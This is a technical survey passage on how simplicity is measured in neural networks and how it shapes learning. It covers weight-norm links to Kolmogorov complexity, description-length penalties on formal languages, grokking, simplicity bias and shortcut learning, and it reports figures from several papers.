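Mingard and colleagues call their Lempel-Ziv measure a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, and suggest exploring how their results relate to the optimality of Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg cites their paper as an example of a mistaken hope, but considers their finding that certain networks resemble one popular compressor interesting and possibly important. No compressor that anyone can run has the scope on which Solomonoff's guarantee depends, so the resemblance does not give the networks that guarantee. The compressor has a particular bias, and the useful question is which data suit that bias.

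Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so the finding is probably not an artifact of one compressor. But these results don't show that any of the measures is related to K. Even if one were, the relationship would mean little for functions this small, because a list of 128 outputs takes only 128 bits to write out, and changing the universal machine can change K by far more than that.

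The objection does not affect the measurements. If a network with random weights tends to produce repetitive outputs, it learns repetitive targets well, and it loses this advantage when that tendency weakens. But using this result to explain why networks succeed on real data requires showing that real data are simple in the same sense.

### The smallest weights that compute a function

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), Tiberiu Musat proves a theorem that connects the size of a looped transformer's weights to K. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence by letting each position collect information from the others. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly until it halts. Musat's version adds one blank position to its working space at every step, so it can run any program.

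Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. The size of a network with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on is

‖θ‖ₚᵖ = |θ₁|ᵖ + |θ₂|ᵖ + …, with p ≥ 1.

For p = 2 this is the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalises. The theorem considers all networks, however large, that compute a function f, and takes the one with the smallest ‖θ‖ₚᵖ. For that network,

‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

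where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The proof shows that the left side can't be much smaller than the right, and then that it needn't be much larger.

**From network to program.** Write N for ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ. Each non-zero weight is at least δ in size and adds at least 1 to N, so there are at most N of them. A short program for f can therefore store the network as follows:

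1. Remove every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero. The remaining weights fit into matrices with about N rows and N columns at most.
2. For each row, record how many entries are non-zero. This takes a number of bits proportional to N.
3. For each non-zero entry, record its column, which takes log₂ N bits, and its value. All the values together take a number of bits proportional to N.
4. Add a fixed program that rebuilds the network and runs it.

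The total is N log₂ N bits plus some multiple of N. K(f) can't be larger than this, so N must be at least about K(f) / log₂ K(f).

**From program to network.** Now take the shortest program for f, with n bits. Storing each bit in its own weight could take n non-zero weights. Musat needs fewer because the position of a weight also carries information:

1. Take a square matrix with b rows, where b is about n / (log₂ n)². Set k of its entries to δ and the rest to zero. There are at least (b²/k)ᵏ ways to choose the k entries, so the choice can store k log₂(b²/k) bits. A value of k close to n / log₂ n is enough to store the whole program.
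2. Add a small circuit that moves through the matrix one entry at a time and copies the program into the working space. Its size is proportional to b, which is much smaller than k when n is large.
3. Add a fixed set of weights that imitates a universal machine and runs the program.

The logarithm has the same origin in both halves: it takes about log₂ n bits to say where a weight is.

### Limits of the theorem

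The two sides approach each other very slowly in this construction. For a program of a million bits, n / log₂ n is about 50,000, but Musat's formula for k gives about 375,000 non-zero entries. For a trillion bits, the formula still gives about twice n / log₂ n.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish between functions whose complexity differs only slightly. If one function's shortest program is 30 bits shorter than another's, the universal prior makes it about a billion times as likely. But if both programs are about a million bits long, the theorem doesn't show which function needs smaller weights. For the same reason, the theorem holds for K on every universal machine, so it can't help anyone choose between machines.

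Another limit is that the theorem assumes training finds the global optimum over networks of every size, which it may not do. Musat proves that this optimum, which minimises the training loss plus a weight penalty, compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code based on K. The proof also assumes that someone has matched the penalty to the length of that code. Nobody knows this length in advance, but a rough estimate of its logarithm is enough.

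The result doesn't seem to extend to typical networks with random weights either. The smallest norm depends on the most compact way to compute a function, whereas the frequencies Mingard and colleagues measured depend on how many ways there are. Musat considers drawing each weight independently in larger and larger looped networks. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost every network fails to output anything. So a normal distribution over weights doesn't automatically give the universal prior over programs. Musat calls this a partial result because the first case might still lead to some other sensible prior.

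### Other networks, other measures

In networks without loops, a small norm corresponds to a small circuit or a simple logical formula rather than a short program. According to Musat, Arthur Jacot's 2025 paper *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* studies ResNets, whose layers each add a correction to their input. For any real-valued function, it relates the smallest weight norm of a ResNet that approximates the function to the size of the smallest circuit that does so, with bounds in both directions. Musat also cites a result by Mingard and others for two-layer networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. In these networks, the norm corresponds to the function's complexity when written in disjunctive normal form, as a list of conditions joined by "or", each made of simple tests joined by "and".

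A rule can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. The rule "accept a string of 20 bits if it contains an odd number of 1s" has a short program and a circuit of 19 gates. In disjunctive normal form it needs 524,288 conditions, because each condition can cover only one of the accepted strings. Program length and circuit size can also conflict, as they did for the short, slow program and the long table. A penalty on weights could therefore favour the program in a looped transformer and the table in a ResNet.

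In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed new penalties for transformers instead of studying the usual weight norm. They start from the two-part code of the minimum description length principle, with a prior over the weights that sets how many bits each setting takes. They call a code universal if its best total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant, whatever the data. This requires a model that can compute every computable function, and a prior that gives each function f at least one setting of the weights with a length close to K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f.

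No transformer of fixed size meets the first requirement, because its time and memory are limited. But Shaw and colleagues prove that a series of codes for larger and larger transformers can approach a universal code. In their construction, most of the weights form an interpreter for a Turing machine, and the program is stored in adjustable vectors placed before the input. A program of n bits then gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

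Shaw and colleagues also built a penalty that ordinary training can minimise, using a prior made of several bell curves that adapt to the weights. On an algorithmic task, this penalty favoured a hand-built solution that was highly compressible and generalised well. But standard training from random weights failed to find such solutions, so a penalty can favour a good solution that training doesn't reach. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only up to a constant and in the limit of large models, and that imitating a Turing machine wastes a transformer's ability to do many calculations in parallel.

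### Changing the weights without changing the function

Anyone who uses the norm of a trained network to judge how simple its function is faces another problem. Different weights can compute exactly the same function but have very different norms. Take one ReLU neuron with an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, so that the output for an input x is

v × max(0, ux).

Multiplying the weight u by 10 and dividing the weight v by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But if both weights start at 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01.

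The same change affects flatness, another popular sign of good generalisation. A network is flat if its training loss hardly rises when its weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1 and the loss is squared error, so both versions of the neuron fit perfectly. If we add 0.1 to v, the original neuron outputs 1.1 and has a loss of 0.01. The rescaled neuron outputs 2 and has a loss of 1, so it is 100 times as sharp in this direction.

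Both numbers changed while the function stayed the same, so neither can be a property of the function alone. One solution is to take the smallest norm among all networks that compute the function, as Musat does, but nobody can calculate that in general. Another is to change each weight in proportion to its size, as a measure called adaptive sharpness does. For example, raising both weights by 10% has the same effect on either version of the neuron.

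### Measuring the function directly

A third way is to ignore the weights and examine the outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, do this with a measure they call effective degree, which reflects how much a network's output bends between data points. It works as follows:

1. Pick two data points x₁ and x₂ and move in a straight line from one to the other, through the inputs αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ with α between 0 and 1.
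2. Record the network's output at several points on the line.
3. Fit a polynomial c₀T₀ + c₁T₁ + … + c_K T_K to these outputs, where Tₖ is a standard wave-like polynomial of degree k (a Chebyshev polynomial).
4. Calculate |c₁| + 2|c₂| + 3|c₃| + … + K|c_K|, and average the result over many pairs of data points.

An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line has c₀ = c₁ = 1/2 and an effective degree of 0.5. One that swings between 0 and 1 five times can have c₀ = c₅ = 1/2, which gives an effective degree of 2.5. If the function is a polynomial in many variables, its degree along a randomly chosen line almost certainly equals its full degree, so measuring only along random lines doesn't underestimate its complexity.

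Rescaling the weights has no effect on this measure, but rescaling the outputs does. Doubling a classifier's raw scores doubles their effective degree without changing its decisions. A second version of the measure avoids this by dividing by the sum of the |cₖ|.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR10 with 27 combinations of training settings and compared several measures with the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Effective degree correlated most strongly with the gap, ahead of sharpness and adaptive sharpness. Networks with larger weight norms tended to have smaller gaps. They also examined versions of CLIP, a model of images and captions, that other researchers had trained further on ImageNet. Among versions trained on blends of pairs of images, effective degree again rose with the gap, while both kinds of sharpness fell. Since adaptive sharpness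 did no better than ordinary sharpness here, rescaling can't be the only problem with flatness.

A correlation could arise because some other feature of training affects both quantities. The stronger evidence comes from experiments that added effective degree to the training loss as a penalty:

| Model and test data | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR10 | 87.80% | 90.82% |
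| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet | 71.37% | 72.76% |
| The same, with a better training recipe | 74.42% | 75.01% |
| CLIP, average of five altered versions of ImageNet | 53.69% | 55.29% |
| BERT (a language model), deciding whether one sentence implies another | 70.28% | 71.12% |

The CLIP figures are for the larger of two versions. On CIFAR10, two methods that train for flatness reached 87.85%, about the same as training with no penalty. Part of the penalty's gain on CIFAR10 came from a variant that uses the correct labels at both ends of each line, but the penalty reached 90.00% without it. The gain for BERT is smaller than the variation between training runs.

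The penalty depends on suitable data. When Zhang, Li and colleagues drew the lines between random noise instead of real images, the correlation weakened slightly and the penalty worked poorly. They also report that the penalty can fail when the simplest features in the data are not the ones that generalise robustly.

### The measures side by side

"Simplicity" has stood for many quantities so far, and they differ in whether anyone can calculate them as well as in what they favour:

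| Measure | What it counts | Can anyone compute it? | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | Adjustable numbers in the model | Yes | Small models, but it can't separate two settings of the same network |
| Kolmogorov complexity, K | Bits in the shortest program | No, only upper limits | Short programs, however slow |
| Levin's Kt | Program length plus the logarithm of running time | In principle, by a huge search | Short programs, unless they are extremely slow |
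| Circuit size | Gates in the smallest circuit | In principle, but rarely in practice | Little total computation for inputs of a fixed length |
| Weakness | Statements compatible with the hypothesis | Yes, for small vocabularies | Hypotheses that rule out little |
| Lempel-Ziv length | New patterns in the list of outputs | Yes | Outputs that repeat earlier passages |
| Frequency under random weights | Share of weight settings that compute the function | Only by sampling, for common functions | Whatever the architecture produces often |
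| Weight norm of one network | Total size of its weights | Yes | Small weights, but rescaling can change it |
| Smallest weight norm for a function | Total size of the smallest weights that compute it | Not for looped transformers | Short programs in looped transformers, small circuits in ResNets |
| Sharpness | Rise in the loss when the weights change slightly | Approximately | Flat solutions, but rescaling can change it |
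| Effective degree | How much the output bends between data points | Approximately, by sampling | Outputs that change smoothly near the data |

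## How the penalty and the amount of data change the learned rule

Training usually minimises a network's error plus a penalty, and the choice of penalty can determine which rule the network learns. The clearest tests use formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Researchers can build a network that follows such a rule perfectly, then check whether it scores better under a given penalty than networks that only approximate the rule.

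### An exact network for Rule A

Rule A, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, is a common test case. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, hand-built a network that follows it exactly for strings of any length. The network is a small LSTM, which reads a string one letter at a time and keeps a running memory. One of its three memory values goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b, so the string is complete when that value returns to zero.

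Lan and colleagues also trained networks of the same size in the usual way, with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best of these networks had trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It handled strings with up to 72 a's correctly, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. On test strings with up to 1,500 a's, it got 77.3% of the predictable letters right, while the exact network got 100%.

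On the training data, though, the two networks had the same average loss to three decimal places, so the choice between them depended on the penalty. The table gives the lowest score at or near each network, which Lan and colleagues found by varying its weights along two random directions:

| Score (lower is better) | Exact network | Best trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
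| Loss + 0.1 × sum of the weights' sizes (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss + 0.1 × sum of the squared weights (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Both weight penalties strongly favour the network that gets long strings wrong. The exact network needs large weights, many of them 127, to keep its counter from drifting. The L2 penalty for a weight of 127 is 127², or 16,129, compared with only 0.19 for a weight of 0.437. The description-length penalty is instead based on the number of bits needed to write each weight as a fraction. In this code, 127/1 takes 19 bits and 437/1000 takes 41, so 127 counts as simpler than 0.437.

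Lan and colleagues compared scores here and did not train a network with the description-length penalty. A tiny change in a weight can abruptly change the length of the fraction that encodes it, so the penalty has no useful gradient for training. The researchers acknowledge that they explored only a small part of the possible weights, and that a bad network with a shorter description could exist elsewhere.

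### Three penalties on six languages

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm to search for networks under each penalty. The algorithm makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones with better scores, so it doesn't need a gradient. Each population started with one exact network for the language, and the search could change both its weights and its structure.

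The training data for each language were 500 strings. Abudy and colleagues then measured how many bits the selected network needed to encode test strings, and compared this with the lowest possible average. The table gives the excess, so an exact network scores about 0%:

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
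| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in order | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| A small fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The negative figure is possible because the test set is finite. The searches with no penalty still had a limit on the size of the network.)

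The description-length penalty came closest to the ideal for every language. Under the other penalties, the search moved away from the exact network because it found others that fitted the training strings better. For the language with two kinds of brackets, the network selected with L2 had learned accidental patterns in the training sample, so it encoded the training strings in 5.9% fewer bits than the exact network but needed 21.3% more bits than the ideal on the test strings.

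Much of the difference between methods on the simplest languages came from letting the search change the network's structure. When Abudy and colleagues allowed it to change only the weights, every method stayed within 0.2% of the ideal on the first two languages. The gap remained for harder languages, and on the fragment of English the excess over the ideal was 0.8% with the description-length penalty, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

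The comparison also favors the description-length penalty. Some of the exact networks it kept, including the one for a single kind of bracket, came from earlier searches that used the same penalty. The networks for nested sums and English are a fairer test because Abudy and colleagues built them by hand. For nested sums, the search shortened the network's description from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy on the test strings.

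But the description-length penalty didn't always keep the exact rule. For two kinds of brackets and for English, it selected a much smaller network that predicted about 2% worse than the exact one. The experiment also doesn't support the paper's claim that the penalty works whatever the training method, because Abudy and colleagues could test only L1, L2 and no penalty with gradient descent. In all three cases, training that started from the exact weights moved away from them and ended at networks with an excess of 0.1% to 5%.

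### Grokking: from memorising to calculating

Sometimes a network first memorises its training data and learns a general rule only much later, which researchers call grokking. A typical task is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. The network soon gets every training sum right but fails on new ones. After many more training steps, its accuracy on new sums rises to nearly 100%. Both solutions fit the training data, so training error can't explain the change.

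Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe it as a competition between two mechanisms inside the network, one that stores answers and one that calculates them. Three conditions are enough to produce the delay:

- Both mechanisms get the training examples right, but only the calculation works on new ones.
- The calculation is more efficient, meaning that it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights.
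- The calculation takes longer to learn.

The network memorises first because that is quicker. Weight decay then shifts it from the stored answers to the calculation, since this lowers the penalty without raising the error. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time. The model generalised at once when both mechanisms learned equally fast, and it never generalised when the calculation was less efficient than memorising.

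The amount of data matters because each new example adds an answer to a stored table, but doesn't lengthen a rule that already computes the answers correctly. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 96, storing each one takes about 6.6 bits. A 2,000-bit rule therefore has a shorter description than the table only when there are more than about 300 examples.

Varma and colleagues predicted a similar critical size for weights and confirmed two previously unreported consequences. When they continued training a network that had learned to calculate, but on far fewer examples, it went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed. Near the critical size, networks could end up with a mixture of the two mechanisms. One such network improved late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but reached only 83% test accuracy.

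### What weight decay contributes

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained a model with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example. The weights started at (−1, 1) and quickly reached about (0, 2), where the model ignores the first number and doubles the second, so it would answer 8 for 3 + 4. Weight decay then moved the weights slowly along the line of perfect fits to (1, 1), where the sum of their squares is lowest on that line and the model adds correctly.

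Musat proved that larger networks behave similarly if their outputs change smoothly with the weights and both the training steps and the weight decay are very small. After memorisation, the error only keeps the network close to a perfect fit, while weight decay moves the weights in whichever direction shrinks them fastest without spoiling that fit.

The smallest weights don't have to give the intended rule. "Double the second number" also fits Musat's one example. If that had been the rule to learn, the model would have been right at (0, 2), and weight decay would have replaced a correct rule with a wrong one. This also explains how a weight penalty can help with clock addition and do harm with Rule A. It favours the general rule only if the network can compute that rule with small weights, and the exact LSTM can't. (Musat's theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*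 links small weights to short programs, but for looped transformers and not for LSTMs.)

Most measurements fit this account. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 training runs showed a delay, and in all 14 the weights were smaller when the network generalised than when it had memorised. Networks whose weights shrank faster generalised sooner. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) tracked a network's compressed size, which peaked at memorisation and fell as the network began to generalise. A network trained without a penalty stayed complex and never generalised.

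The effect also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression, though only with unusual starting weights. It disappeared when they removed the penalty. In separate experiments with neural networks, they added random, irrelevant bits to each input, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

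But weight decay isn't always necessary. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that some networks grokked modular arithmetic without it, while their weights grew throughout training. In a control experiment that matched the size of the weights, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) found that generalisation followed a drop in spectral entropy, which roughly measures how many independent directions a network's internal activity uses. Shrinking the weights is therefore one way to reach a general rule, but it may sometimes be only a side effect of a change in how the network represents its inputs.

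### When a more complex rule is worth its bits

So far, the general rule has usually been the simpler one when the data set is large enough. But the more complex rule often predicts better, and then the amount of data determines which rule has the shorter total description. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Tom Marty and colleagues use the two-part minimum description length principle to predict the switch from the simpler rule to the more complex one.

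If L(h) is again the description length of a rule h, and d(h) is the average number of bits needed to encode one label with its help, the expected total for N examples is

L(h) + N × d(h).

The description of the rule is a fixed cost, while the cost of the labels grows with N. Suppose the complex rule has the longer description but predicts better. Its total is lower when

L(complex) + N × d(complex) < L(simple) + N × d(simple),

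which rearranges to

N > (L(complex) − L(simple)) / (d(simple) − d(complex)).

The threshold number of examples is the extra bits in the complex rule divided by the bits it saves per example. If the complex rule takes 200 more bits and saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner chooses it once there are more than 2,000 examples.

The formula also explains why the description-length penalty favored a smaller network over the exact one for two kinds of brackets. The smaller network saved 252 bits of description and needed about 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, or 0.0175 bits per string. At that rate, the exact network would have the lower total only with more than about 14,400 training strings.

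If two rules predict the training labels equally well, the denominator is zero and there is no threshold. The shorter rule then keeps its advantage no matter how many examples are added from the same source.

### Shape, colour and watermark

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on pictures of handwritten digits, which a small network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Each picture could contain three kinds of clue:

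- The shape of the digit, which determines the label in every setting, apart from any labels that they flipped at random.
- Its colour, red or green. The pictures belonged to two groups, and the link between colour and label was reversed in one of them.
- A watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. It showed which group the picture belonged to, but only to a network that had memorised the patterns.

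In one experiment without watermarks, three-quarters of the pictures belonged to the same group. Colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time, leaving 0.81 bits to encode per label, while shape could predict every label. Because colour is much easier to learn, the theory predicts that a network should use it when data are scarce and switch to shape when data are plentiful, and the trained networks did so.

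In another experiment, Marty and colleagues made the two groups equally large, so colour alone predicted nothing. They also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy and left 0.61 bits per label to encode. A network that had learned all 100 watermark patterns could identify a picture's group, combine it with the colour and predict every label, including the flipped ones. If this rule took 3,000 more bits to describe than the shape rule, it would give a shorter total description after about 4,900 examples. The trained networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data. With more data they switched to the watermarks, and a network that relies on those fails on pictures with unfamiliar watermarks.

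Too little data can therefore leave a network relying on a simple shortcut, while too much can lead it to a complex clue that works only in the training environment. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes protect against the complex clue. This is hard to do in practice because someone has to know which clue will remain reliable, and an ordinary held-out score wouldn't help with that. Held-out pictures from the same source contain the same watermarks, so the score rises when the network switches to them, and only pictures from another source would reveal the problem.

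To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues first estimated a description length for each clue. They trained networks on data in which only that clue was informative, and used prequential coding to calculate the description length from the learning curves. They then trained new networks on the full pictures and shuffled one clue at a time among the test pictures. The network relied more on the clue whose shuffling caused the larger drop in accuracy. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed gradually, though, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

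This is strong evidence that the trade-off matters in small networks on artificial pictures. It is weaker evidence about simplicity in general, because the description lengths were measured using the same kind of network whose behaviour they predicted. A clue counted as simple if such networks could learn it from few examples, so it is unsurprising that they also use it first when several clues are present. The result doesn't show that networks favour short programs in Kolmogorov's sense.

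### Useful features that networks ignore

Earlier experiments found networks so biased toward simple features that they used no others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, while classes that alternate in five bands require four.

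In one data set, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. After training networks on these pictures, Shah and colleagues shuffled one half at a time among the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference, so the networks relied only on the digits. Marty's formula implies that an ideal compressor would also ignore the photographs, because they save no bits once the digits predict every label.

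The formula is harder to reconcile with another of their data sets, in which the simplest feature could reach at most 95% accuracy because it carried no information for a tenth of the examples. Each of the other features could reach 100%, but the networks still relied only on the simplest one. A more complex feature would save 0.1 bits per example, so an ideal compressor should switch to it once there are enough data. Either there were too few data for the savings to outweigh the longer description of the rule, or training failed to find the rule with the shorter total description.

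Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such results depend on artificial data in which features are easy to define. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have it.

Other researchers have tried to weaken the preference for simple features. Shah and colleagues found that two standard remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, can fail to do so. In 2022 Damien Teney and colleagues proposed training a varied set of models on the same data, so that some would use features other than the simplest. In 2023 Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues proposed training a simple model first, then penalising the final model for relying on the same information. Both methods widen the range of features used, but someone still needs a reason to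 trust the more complex features, which may also be misleading cues such as watermarks.

### Hiding the shortcut from a language model

Another remedy is to control what the model can read. A language model that reasons step by step usually writes all its working into one growing text and can read all of it before each step. A recursive model instead opens a new text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer. For example, to compute (2 × 2)² + 1, it would work out 2 × 2 in a text that contains only that subproblem.

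*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this restriction makes little difference as long as new problems come from the same source as the training problems. A model that reads the full text can imitate the recursive one with only a constant factor more parameters, so the error bound for short descriptions grows by at most a constant factor, plus a fixed number of bits.

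The second result concerns new situations. Suppose a rule that reads the full text fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Then it answers at least one training subproblem correctly within the full text but incorrectly when the subproblem appears alone. If it answered every training subproblem correctly alone, it would be one of the fitting rules that need only the subproblem, so it could not be shorter than all of them.

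They illustrate the danger with a version of Rule A in which 0 and 1 replace a and b. If the training data contain every string of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 are positive. A list of these two strings can be shorter than the general rule, but this again depends on the language in which the rules are written. As a grammar, for example, the list is one character longer.

Yang, Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model on nested arithmetic expressions whose full working was at most 595 tokens long (a token is a word or symbol), then tested them on longer ones:

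| Length of the working, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Model that reads the full text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The way the models handled position, rather than shortcuts, may be the main reason for this collapse. The models learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and the full-text model had no training examples for positions far beyond 595. The recursive model seldom reached such positions because its texts were short. Its accuracy also fell in the longest tests, where some of its texts were longer than any in training.

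To test shortcuts more directly, Yang, Li and colleagues built six training sets in which some feature of the full text, such as an intermediate value that the model could copy, always matched the answer. They then tested the models on expressions of the same format in which the match no longer held. The full-text model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it gave the shortcut's answer in 70% to 99% of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to the shortcut, scored between 86% and 99.7%.

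These tests show that the full-text model learned the shortcuts and that hiding them helped, but not that the model learned them because they were shorter, since Yang, Li and colleagues did not measure the description length of either rule. The method also requires someone to know in advance which parts of the text are irrelevant, and it doesn't protect against a misleading clue inside the subproblem.
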